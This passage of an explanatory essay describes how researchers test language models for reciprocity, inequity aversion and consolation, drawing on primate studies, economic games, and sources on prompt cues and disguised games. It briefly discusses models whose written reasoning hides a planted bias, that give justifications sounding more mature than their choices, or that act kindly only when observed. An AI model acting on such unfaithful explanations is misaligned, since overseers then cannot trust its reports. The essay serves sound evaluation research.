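# Testing language models for reciprocity, fairness and consolation without explicit rules

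## The behaviours, the experiments they come from and how language models are trained

Reciprocity is, roughly, responding in kind to good or bad treatment, inequity aversion is objecting to unequal rewards, and consolation is comforting somebody who is upset. Economists, psychologists and primatologists study these social behaviours in people and other animals. Researchers now run versions of their tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in text and produce more text. The subject model is the language model the researcher is studying, and its partner is the person, other model or fixed script it interacts with.

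Suppose a subject model has ten dollars to divide with a partner and hands over five. Or suppose the partner reports a humiliating failure halfway through a shared job, and the subject model stops working to write it a few kind words. Nobody told the model to do either, but each act shows rather little on its own. The model could have handed over five dollars to repay something the partner did earlier, because it dislikes coming out ahead, or because it habitually halves whatever there is to divide. These would be quite different findings, but the transcript would look the same in all three cases.

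### Reciprocity

Reciprocity means treating a partner better or worse because of how that partner acted earlier. It is direct when the earlier act was aimed at the one who now responds, as when a woman helps her neighbour move a sofa because he watered her plants the month before. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. The same woman might lend her ladder to a newcomer who has never done anything for her, because she has seen the newcomer help other people on the street. In generalised reciprocity, someone who has received a kindness passes it on to somebody else, as when a driver who has been let into a queue lets in another driver. This falls outside the strict definition because the second driver did nothing earlier to prompt the favour, but it is still called reciprocity because it is a response to a favour received.

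Direct and generalised reciprocity can be hard to tell apart. In *Morality and the Social Instincts*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2003) described how his team distinguished them in captive chimpanzees. Observers recorded who groomed whom in the morning, gave the colony bundles of leafy branches around noon, and logged nearly 7,000 interactions over the food. Adults shared more with individuals who had groomed them earlier. The extra sharing went specifically to the groomer, which counts against a "good mood" effect, in which a well-groomed chimpanzee is generous to everyone. Chimpanzees holding food also protested more at those who had not groomed them. Because the sharing came between half an hour and two hours after the grooming, de Waal inferred that the chimpanzees remembered being groomed.

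The concept closest to reciprocity is altruism, which *Fairness and Retaliation* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) describes as unconditional kindness. A subject model that is equally generous to a partner who helped it and a partner who cheated it has shown kindness but not reciprocity. To find reciprocity, the researcher has to vary what the partner did and see whether this changes how the model treats the partner.

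Fehr and Gächter also distinguish reciprocity from returning favours in the hope of getting more. They reserve the word for responses that cost something and bring no material gain, now or later. In the anonymous, one-off experiments they review, between 40 and 66 percent of subjects made reciprocal choices, while 20 to 30 percent behaved completely selfishly. Reciprocity in this sense includes revenge, so a researcher who looks only for kindness will miss much of it. Fehr and Gächter report an emerging consensus that people are more willing to punish harm than to reward kindness.

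### Inequity aversion

Inequity aversion is a negative response to unequal rewards for the same work. Disadvantageous inequity aversion is a response to getting less than a partner, as when a waiter learns that a colleague earns two pounds an hour more for identical shifts and stops volunteering for overtime. Advantageous inequity aversion is a response to getting more, as when the better-paid colleague learns of the gap, feels uncomfortable and asks the manager to close it. People show both forms. In *Natural normativity*, de Waal (2014) notes that most animal studies have covered only the disadvantageous form. He considers the advantageous form the mark of a full sense of fairness.

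Economists often write the two dislikes as separate penalties. If a player receives *x* and the partner receives *y*, the player's satisfaction is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where α measures how much the player minds being behind and β how much the player minds being ahead. Take a player with α = 0.5 who can accept 2 dollars out of 10 or refuse and leave both sides with nothing. Accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, which is worse than zero, so the player refuses free money. Being ahead works differently. Each extra dollar that a player keeps from a fixed sum widens the gap by two dollars, so once β passes 0.5 the player does best by splitting evenly. The two numbers are independent, and a subject model could have either without the other.

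Disappointment is easy to mistake for disadvantageous inequity aversion. A disappointed subject rejects a reward because a better one was in view, whatever the partner received. For example, a child who sees chocolate biscuits on the shelf may refuse a plain one even when no other child is present. Researchers still dispute whether inequity or disappointment explains the best-known animal result, in which capuchin monkeys refused cucumber while a neighbour got grapes.

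### Consolation

Consolation is friendly contact that a bystander offers to someone in distress, as when a passer-by sits down next to a stranger who is crying at a bus stop. Primatologists started with a narrower definition. De Waal defines consolation as reassurance from an uninvolved third party to one of the combatants after a fight, and his typical case is a juvenile chimpanzee putting an arm around a screaming adult male who has just lost to a rival. In *Animal Moral Psychologies*, the philosophers Susana Monsó and Andrews use the term more broadly to mean comforting an individual in distress, often but not always after a conflict. This broader sense is the useful one for language models.

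Consolation has to come from a bystander. When one of the fighters makes the friendly approach, primatologists call it reconciliation, and de Waal regards that as mostly self-interested, since the fighter has a relationship to repair. A model test can confuse the two if the partner is upset about the subject model's own mistake, because kind words may then be only an apology.

Practical help differs from consolation. De Waal uses the term "targeted helping" for cases where an animal fits its aid to another's specific needs in a new situation. He describes Kuni, a bonobo at Twycross Zoo in England, who caught a starling, carried the stunned bird to the top of the tallest tree, spread its wings with her hands and threw it towards the edge of the enclosure. The juvenile who put an arm around the loser offered comfort but solved none of the loser's problems. Monsó and Andrews accordingly treat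 consolation and helping as separate forms of care. A language model offers both in words, often in the same reply, so anyone scoring the reply has to count them separately. For example, "That sounds miserable, I'm sorry" is consolation, and "restore the file from yesterday's backup" is help.

### Building blocks of morality

These behaviours interest people outside primatology because they bear on where morality comes from. De Waal sides with Darwin, who thought that morality grew out of social instincts, against what he calls "Veneer Theory", the view that morality is a thin cultural layer over a selfish nature. He traces that view to the Victorian biologist Thomas Henry Huxley. If Darwin was right, some animals should have parts of morality without having all of it. De Waal calls empathy and reciprocity "building blocks" of morality, meaning that human morality could not exist without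 them but also needs more.

He thinks the behaviour itself matters less than the capacity underneath it. Ants and chimpanzees both share food, but probably from quite different urges, so he does not count food-sharing itself as a building block. He counts whatever produces the sharing, such as tolerance or sensitivity to another's needs. This condition bears directly on tests of software, because an observer who has recorded an even split or a kind word has so far recorded only the behaviour.

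Even de Waal thinks other primates lack moral judgement about how anyone ought to be treated, which goes beyond gratitude or resentment at one's own treatment. The capuchins' sense of fairness, if it deserves the name, was egocentric on his reading, because the monkey with the grapes did not share them. Monsó and Andrews collect further requirements from philosophers, including self-awareness, reflective scrutiny of one's own motives, and the ability to make rules and act on them. The psychologist Michael Tomasello holds that animals lack the particular kinds of cooperation and joint intentionality (roughly, two parties' shared grasp of a goal as "ours") that moral agency needs. Monsó and Andrews add that these debates sometimes suffer from the lack of any agreed theory of morality. Researchers can test for reciprocity without settling these debates, but a positive result is evidence about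 reciprocity. Concluding from it that the model is moral needs a separate argument, which even the primatologists most sympathetic to animal morality have not supplied.

### Five games

Much of the evidence on people comes from economic games, short exercises with fixed rules in which players' choices determine what everyone earns. The rules below follow Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, except for the numbers for the public goods game, which come from Fehr and Gächter.

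- In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player. The second player can do nothing about the decision.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed amounts, and if the responder refuses, both receive nothing.
- In the trust game, a trustor sends any part of a sum to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies the amount on the way, usually by three. The trustee then returns as much or as little as he or she likes.
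- In the public goods game, each of four players holds 20 tokens and decides, at the same time as the others, how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who put in nothing.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator earns 1.

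In most of these games, the choice is easy for a player who cares only about money. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whether the other player cooperates (7 against 5) or defects (3 against 1), although mutual cooperation gives the pair the highest total. The public goods game has the same structure. Four players end with 32 tokens each if they all contribute everything and 20 each if they all keep everything, but each token contributed returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it.

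The games differ in what they allow a player to express. Thielmann and colleagues distinguish unconditional concern for others, which a player can show even when nobody can respond, from conditional concern, which needs an earlier move to respond to. The dictator game allows only the unconditional kind. If the subject model gave away five of the ten dollars in the opening example in a one-off dictator game, the act cannot have been reciprocity towards that partner, because the partner had not done anything. Responders, trustees and players in repeated games do have earlier moves to respond to.

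A choice rarely points to a single motive. Responders in the ultimatum game very often refuse offers below 30 percent of the sum, and Fehr and Gächter describe a standing disagreement among economists about whether they do so because they want equal outcomes (inequity aversion) or because they want to punish an unkind intention (negative reciprocity). Thielmann and colleagues recommend combining games, or variants of one game, so that the motives predict different choices.

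### How language models are trained

A chimpanzee's habits come from evolution and experience. A language model's come from training, which has two main stages.

In pretraining, developers train a large neural network on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web and from books. The network predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and after each attempt an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right token more likely next time. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given the first half of a story about two friends and a restaurant bill, it produces a plausible second half. People's customs about sharing and sympathy appear throughout the training text, as do published accounts of the ultimatum game.

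Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a certain character. Developers first train the model on example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. They then have it produce many replies and adjust its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from another model following written guidelines, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. A considerate manner can help a reply score well.

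After training, people use the model by giving it a prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including any standing instructions from the developer or experimenter, the user's message and the conversation so far. The weights normally stay fixed during a test, so a subject model can respond to what a partner did earlier only if the prompt contains a record of it or the model can look one up.

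A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a process called sampling, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. If a model would refuse a low offer in 30 percent of runs, a researcher who runs the scenario once will probably see it accept and may conclude that it never refuses.

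An agent is a language model connected to tools through other software. The model writes a command, such as one to search a folder, message another agent or transfer credits. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes its next command. An agent with a payment tool can transfer credits to a partner and have fewer left for its own task, whereas a subject model in a plain chat can only write that it would share them.

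## What "without explicit rules" means and what else could explain the behaviour

An explicit rule is a norm stated in words, such as "divide rewards equally" or "comfort a colleague who is upset". Researchers who report that a language model shared or consoled without explicit rules could mean any of three things:

- The prompt contained no instruction to behave that way.
- The developers did not teach the model to behave that way in post-training.
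- The model did not consult a stated rule when it acted, whatever its prompt or training contained.

A prompt can be free of rules even if the model learned a rule in training and uses it to answer. Suppose developers train a model on the guideline "be fair". A researcher then asks it to divide ten dollars, without mentioning fairness, and the model writes "I should be fair" before giving away five. The model apparently used the rule from its training. Most studies can only ensure that the prompt has no rules, because the researchers write the prompt themselves but use a model that a company has already trained.

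### Rules in the prompt

A prompt can imply the rule without using the word "fair". *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests of moral competence for using ready-made scenarios that already highlight the morally important features. A prompt about "your exhausted partner, who did most of the work and got nothing" makes the expected response almost explicit. If the model instead sees the line "partner: 0 credits" in a payment log, it has to notice the inequality itself.

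Experimenters can also give cues without meaning to. Clever Hans was a German horse who tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hooves, and an official inquiry in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping, and Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried. A researcher who hopes to find generosity in a language model can similarly give away the answer through the choice of adjectives in a prompt.

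### Rules in training

Showing that training contained no rule is much harder. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2024) reran eight published experiments on four models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat. Developers had trained all four partly on human ratings of their replies. Claude 2.1 had also criticised and revised its own answers against a list of written principles, and its developer had trained it further on the results. Its training had therefore included explicit rules, whatever prompt the researchers used. OpenAI had published too little about GPT-4's training data for outsiders to check whether it contained such rules.

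Developers can also train a norm into a model without writing it down. If raters consistently prefer the kinder of two replies, the model becomes kinder without being told to. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called this kind of thing "pattern-governed behavior". In his 1974 definition, which Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, the behaviour shows a pattern because something has selectively reinforced the tendency to produce it, rather than because the one behaving intends the pattern. A researcher should therefore ask whether post-training rewarded the behaviour, as well as whether anyone stated it as a rule. Often both are true, since developers turn broad principles into labels and scores, a process that *Governing AI through character* calls moral compression.

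A base model has had no post-training, so comparing it with the finished assistant can help show what post-training added. But even a base model has learned from human text, which is full of parents telling children to share and advice columns on comforting the bereaved. If "without explicit rules" means that no training text stated the norm, no model trained on ordinary human writing qualifies. A weaker claim is that post-training did not reward the behaviour, which researchers with access to the training records might be able to support.

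### Rules consulted when the model acts

People can conform to a rule without consulting it. English speakers say "a big red bus" and almost never "a red big bus", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. A learner who has memorised that rule and consults it before speaking produces the same phrase, but is following the rule in a stronger sense.

The phrase doesn't settle which rule the speaker conforms to, because any finite record of behaviour fits many rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the philosopher Saul Kripke's famous version of this problem. If someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

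Sharing has the same problem on a smaller scale. A subject model that always gives away five of ten dollars could be halving the sum, making the final totals equal, or giving five whatever the sum. Asking it to divide 20 dollars with a partner who already has 4 can separate all three explanations. Halving means giving 10, equal totals means giving 8 (leaving both with 12), and the fixed gift is still 5.

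This identifies the pattern, but not whether the model consulted a stated rule to produce it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a sentence such as "fairness requires an equal split" is some evidence that a stated rule played a part, though far from conclusive. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer produced by a planted bias without mentioning the bias. Better evidence has to come from inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), distinguishes testing what a model does, finding what information its internal activity encodes, and changing that activity to see whether the behaviour changes too. Only the last can show that the model uses the information.

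A model that shares evenly but cannot say why may still be following a rule, just as the English speakers above follow a rule for their adjectives that they cannot explain. Mitchell describes an experiment in which her group gave people and models visual puzzles and asked for both the solution and the rule behind it. When they solved a puzzle correctly, people stated the intended rule about 90 percent of the time and models about 70 percent. Otherwise, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples by accident. Getting the right result and stating the right rule are partly separate abilities, so a model's failure to explain an even split is only weak evidence that it didn't consult a stated rule. It is no evidence about whether the model's developers rewarded even splits.

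A model that splits evenly may cite fairness when asked afterwards to explain its choice. Almeida and colleagues consider such explanations very unreliable, because models make things up, have no special insight into their own workings and operate under restrictions set by companies. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) analyses 13 models and reports that some gave mature-sounding moral justifications for choices that reflected much less mature moral reasoning. The paper proposes that post-training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it, and calls this "moral ventriloquism".

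A researcher can check for something similar by editing the transcript. If the model gave away five dollars, the researcher can change the record to show it keeping eight, then ask why. The model never made that choice, so any reason it gives must be invented. If it invents reasons readily, what it says about fairness in the unedited version deserves little weight.

### Six rival explanations

A model's behaviour can have several explanations even when the scenario contains no hidden cues. One is a social disposition, which researchers define roughly as a stable tendency to respond to a partner's conduct, rewards or distress across different settings. They have to show that this disposition explains the behaviour better than the alternatives do.

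Experiments on infants show how easily researchers can overlook a rival explanation. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes struggle up a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the babies later reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred helpful behaviour. But the climber also bounced when it reached the top, so the babies may have been responding to the bouncing. In 2012 a second team made it bounce in both the helping and the hindering scenes, and the babies' preference disappeared. The original team replied that the new scenes made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

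One alternative explanation specific to language models is recall. A model may have learned the published result of an experiment and repeat it. Mitchell distinguishes this from what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model works out an answer from similar questions in its training text without having seen the exact one. Changing the names and setting of an experiment may therefore not be enough. A better test also changes the consequences, so that the familiar choice becomes the wrong one.

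Helpfulness to the user is another possible explanation. If the partner is also the user, the model may use kind words only because it is trained to be helpful to users. If the user is the researcher, the model may be producing the behaviour that the prompt shows the researcher hopes to see.

A trained norm is a habit taught in post-training, such as always splitting evenly or always opening with sympathy. A model may have learned such a norm even if it behaves inconsistently. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes models that developers have trained towards chosen values with some success, but whose moral decisions are still brittle and inconsistent.

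Imitation of human text means continuing the prompt as a human writer plausibly would. The simplest version of this explanation predicts that models will give human-like answers with a human-like spread. Almeida and colleagues found instead that the models they tested tended to exaggerate effects found in people and to vary less. Copying can still explain part of the behaviour, but simple copying doesn't explain all of it.

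The model may also produce whatever looks good to an evaluator, because training has rewarded responses that win approval. In a repeated game, kindness may bring a later benefit. Fehr and Gächter's definition of reciprocity excludes kindness done for such a benefit, so a test has to remove the chance of one.

| Rival explanation | Change to the scenario | Prediction of the rival | Prediction of a social disposition |
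|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a known experiment | Use the wording of a familiar sharing game, but make each dollar given away reduce the partner's total | The model still gives the usual amount | The model stops giving |
| Helpfulness to the user | Make the partner a third party, so that kindness slightly delays the user's task | Kindness disappears | Some kindness remains |
| Trained norm | Vary whether the partner earlier helped, cheated or did nothing | The model treats all three alike | Treatment depends on what the partner did |
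| Imitation of human text | Keep the events the same, but present them as a fable, a business log or a thriller | Behaviour follows the genre | Behaviour stays much the same |
| Wish to look good | Make the choice appear private | Kindness falls | Kindness continues |
| Long-run self-interest | Announce a final round, after which the partner leaves for good | Kindness stops in the final round | Kindness continues |

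Some of these changes overlap. A private final round removes both the audience and the chance of repayment, so a drop in generosity there could support either self-interest or a wish to look good. Running the final round once in public and once in private separates the two explanations. The row on trained norms covers only simple norms, so a model trained with rewards for reciprocity itself would pass that test.

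### Performance and competence

A test measures performance, but researchers usually want to learn about competence. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam can perform well without competence, while a student who knows the material can panic and perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf criticise people who study language models for almost always worrying about the first case and overlooking the second.

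A subject model that treats a generous partner and a stingy one exactly alike may have no tendency to reciprocate, but it may also have lost track of which partner did what in a long prompt, or had no room to reason before giving a number. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for conditions like the last two, which affect the result but aren't part of the capacity being tested. They describe a comparison in which people seemed to handle complicated nested sentences better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

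Base models need particular care because they often cannot answer in the format a test requires. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a base model may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. A researcher could compare the model's probabilities for a story in which a character repays a favour and one in which the character ignores it.

Controls can also introduce auxiliary factors. Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave models letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and the models did much worse than with the normal one. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, whose earlier work had found that ability, replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without tools. People have to count too, but they can look back at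 the alphabet. Similarly, a heavily disguised bargaining game may end up measuring arithmetic. One easy safeguard is to ask the model, after its choice, what each partner did and what each option would have paid. If it gets these wrong, its failure to reciprocate is hardly evidence about reciprocity.

Social tests also lack an obvious standard of success. A model that forgives a stingy partner hasn't failed, so the researcher has to decide in advance what pattern would count as reciprocity. Competence then means being able to track the partner's conduct and respond to it. A model could have that ability but rarely use it because its training favours forgiveness.

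### The roadmap for evaluating moral competence

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, applied this distinction to morality in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, the roadmap defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs and moral competence as producing them based on morally relevant considerations. Existing tests mostly measure performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, likewise argue that these tests mainly check whether a model's judgements match human ones.

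The main concern in the roadmap is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* gives a more demanding version of the problem, which is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the same structure as the reasoning the answer appears to express. Haas and colleagues recommend tests that try to prove the model incompetent, using questions unlikely to be in its training data. UAB Reporter mentions one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.

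They also want researchers to vary the wording and format of each question, because models can give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it is multiple-choice or open-ended. Researchers should also change both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model should change its judgment when told about the party, but not when the lie is moved from a Monday to a Tuesday.

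This transfers easily to reciprocity. If a partner sent nothing last time, it matters whether he chose not to pay or a software fault blocked the payment, but his account number is irrelevant. A subject model that punishes a deliberate refusal and a blocked payment equally, or responds differently when the account number changes, is probably not responding to how the partner treated it.

A harder problem, which the roadmap calls pluralism, is that moral standards differ between cultures and settings. An equal split may be fair between strangers but unfair between two people who did very different amounts of work. A researcher who scores every unequal split as unfair builds one theory of fairness into the results. May doubts that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

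How much the facsimile problem matters depends on what counts as the real capacity. Millière and Rathkopf would call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to require the same process that people use, since this refuses to count a capacity as real because it works differently from ours. They compare a model that has memorised a giant table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition that no human uses. Only the second model can add, because its method works on new sums and the table does not. This standard seems right for social behaviour too. A model need not reciprocate for human reasons, but its responses should carry over to new partners, goods and kinds of favour.

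### Whether a learned disposition is just a learned rule

Someone might object that a social disposition is not really different from a trained norm. Training adjusted the model's weights until it behaved in a certain way, and we can always write a rule that describes that behaviour. On this view, a model that has learned to reciprocate has just learned the rule "reciprocate".

Psychologists had a similar argument about human reasoning. In 1996 Steven Sloman divided it into an associative kind, which works by similarity and many soft influences, and a rule-based kind. Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) replied that some systems belong to both. Bayesian belief networks, for instance, combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, which makes them associative by Sloman's criteria, but they do it by explicitly following the rules of probability. If the distinction is unclear even for a system whose workings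 are fully known, it is unlikely to be clearer for a language model.

A narrow rule and a disposition generalise differently. A model that has learned "when dividing money, give half" goes on giving half after its partner cheats, and may do nothing when the scarce good is computing time, because the rule covers only money. A model disposed to reciprocate should change how it treats a partner who cheats, and should also reciprocate when the good is computing time. Whether a model has learned a rule or a disposition is therefore partly an empirical question, and psychologists have treated rule use in people that way. *The case for rules in reasoning* (Smith, Langston and Nisbett, 1992) proposed eight criteria for deciding whether people use abstract rules, and argued that they use several such rules.

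A model that follows a rule may also treat its own lapses differently from one that only has a disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a disposition appears to concern what someone would do, while a rule concerns what they ought to do. Someone who follows a rule of equal shares can recognise an accidental 70–30 split as a mistake. A researcher could make the payment software produce such a split and see whether the subject model corrects it. But a general habit of fixing errors, which post-training may well encourage, would produce the same correction.

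The reply works only against narrow rules. A developer could train a model to "treat partners as they have treated you, in any setting, and make allowances for accidents". That rule would generalise exactly as a disposition to reciprocate does, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. To support the claim that the model reciprocates without explicit rules, researchers would have to look at how it was trained.

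## Designing the scenario: hidden cues, familiar games and real costs

In one possible scenario, two agents are writing separate reports and use credits to search databases. The subject model has credits left, but its partner has run out. To test whether the model will give some away, a researcher has to design the scenario so that a gift would be meaningful.

### Removing the hints

The first draft of such a prompt often gives the answer away:

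> You are Sam, a kind and cooperative researcher. Your exhausted colleague got an unfair deal and has no credits left, while you have plenty. Will you do the right thing and share?

A neutral version sticks to the facts:

> You are agent A. You and agent B are preparing separate reports. Each search costs 1 credit. You have 40 credits and 35 searches left to run. Agent B has 0 credits and 20 searches left. Agents can run searches, save credits, transfer credits or finish early. Choose your next action.

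The rewrite drops the persona, the moral words, the sympathetic adjective and "plenty", which is a judgement about how much the model needs. The model can still work out that agent B is stuck, and that giving away more than 5 credits would leave it too few for its own report. Transfers are now listed among several other options, which makes the generous choice less conspicuous.

A persona alone can determine the result of a test. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open-weight models (ones anyone can download) through a set of games, changing one feature of the set-up at a time. Two models that otherwise cooperated in every round stopped cooperating entirely when given a self-interested persona. An instruction to reason step by step, which most researchers would consider harmless, cut one model's cooperation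 by 99 percentage points.

Even the order of the options can change a model's behaviour. Reversing two options lowered cooperation by 58 points in one model and 40 in another. Such changes of form altered behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes of content, but researchers can't know in advance which models will be affected. Randomising the options controls for the order effect.

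Action labels are harder to neutralise. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses two versions of the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The moralised version offers a choice between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person, which is an obvious hint. The supposedly plain version names the game and labels the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", which aren't neutral words either. Both versions also tell the model to maximise its points, so a model that defects may just be following that instruction.

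A scenario's story can also give away the answer. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, had people and a language model write scenarios for several economic games. One of the dictator games they picked as a good example is about Charles, a rich man who wants to share his wealth with an old friend in financial trouble. A model that continues this story with a generous gift is only following the story's description of Charles.

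One easy way to look for leftover cues is to see whether a very simple program can find them. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on features such as word counts. On several multiple-choice benchmarks, these classifiers predicted the right answers without any of the abilities the benchmarks were meant to measure. A researcher with a few hundred scenarios could train a similar classifier to tell the unequal ones from the equal ones. If it succeeds because "unfortunately" appears only in the unequal ones, the researcher should remove that word.

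Numbers can also be a hint, usually towards selfishness. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories reduced how often models chose the best outcome for everyone by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models, although several hardly changed. The neutral prompt above is full of numbers, so it would be worth also testing a version in which the model has to open a log file to see the balances.

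### Disguising the game

A neutral prompt can still describe an experiment that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. Recognition means that the subject model identifies the scenario as an experiment from that data. Researchers can make recognition harder by changing either the story or the payoffs and keeping the other the same.

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) combined four games with five settings, from a summit of heads of state to a chat between friends. They ran each combination 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. GPT-3.5 responded more to the setting than to the payoffs. GPT-4 responded more to the payoffs, except in the chat between friends, where it cooperated in every game and justified this by the long-term relationship, even when the description of the game contradicted that. These models are long out of date,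 but the design is still useful because it shows how much of the behaviour comes from the setting.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four models each play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and disguised the game step by step. They first removed a sentence that stated the selfish solution, then removed the game's name, then rescaled the payoffs, and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The three larger models cooperated in 89 to 100 percent of rounds until the last step, when their cooperation rates fell to 52, 36 and 47 percent even though the incentives had not changed.

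Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" had triggered the cooperation. That seems right, but the models may still have had some cooperative tendency without those words. Guessing would also produce rates near 50 percent, and the same models struggled with neutral labels in general. On 48 randomly generated games, the best model came close to an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone) in 42 percent, and the worst in none.

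*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a model that does well on famous games. Given anonymous payoff tables, the model found a near-equilibrium strategy in 34 percent of games with two options per player and 2 percent of games with five. Disguising a game can therefore stop a model from understanding it as well as from recognizing it. Researchers should report separately any runs in which the model can't state afterwards what payoff each option would have given.

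Some behaviour stays much the same when a familiar experiment is retold as a different story. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that turned Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people obeyed orders to give someone electric shocks, into a story about sleepiness and driving. The model obeyed in 75 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for the people in the original. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a generous model still contributed about 94 percent of its tokens when a public goods game was retold as a community project, though the retold version was run only once.

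*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about repeated games rather than just recite what they have read. In its tournaments, models faced situations that no published tournament contained. They also developed different styles, despite presumably having read the same literature, and wrote rationales that tracked their opponents' behaviour. The new situations are the best evidence, since different post-training could explain the styles and written rationales are unreliable. But a model that reasons about a game could also recognise it and draw on what it has read.

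A new story may also change the original game's payoffs. For a prisoner's dilemma, Chan and colleagues check that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, that each prefers to defect whatever the other does, and that one player's gain from defecting comes at the other's expense. These conditions are hard to judge by eye. When Chan and colleagues had people and a language model try, the judges accepted up to 85 percent of the scenarios they should have rejected. Writing out the payoff table for every story is slower but much safer.

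Changing the payoffs while keeping the story is a better test of whether a model is repeating a pattern it remembers. Responders in the ultimatum game normally get nothing if they refuse an offer. Bin Tareaf paid them 40 points for refusing a share of 100 points, so a responder who wanted the most points should have refused any offer below 40. People in the ordinary game tend to refuse offers below about a third. A model that responds to the new payoffs would therefore refuse offers of 33 and 37, while one that repeats the human pattern would accept them.

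The models playing as proposers almost never made such offers, so Bin Tareaf gave responders a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50. Only one of the twelve models switched from refusing to accepting at 40, and it was also the only one trained for reasoning. Another refused 30 and below but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the human pattern. A third accepted everything, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. All twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may well do better.

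Finally, the researcher should check whether the model's reasoning names a known game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave models an ultimatum game without naming it. DeepSeek-R1 named it anyway and recalled that proposers in many experiments offer 30 to 40 percent. Such a run tests knowledge of the literature at least as much as fairness. If the reasoning names no game, the researcher can show the model the same instructions in a separate session and ask whether it knows the experiment, as Bin Tareaf did. Asking in the same session before the choice would suggest to the model that it is in a known experiment.

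### Making the choice cost something

Giving something away is generous only if the giver values it. Economists can assume that the people they pay to take part in experiments want the money, but a language model in a chat has nothing to spend it on.

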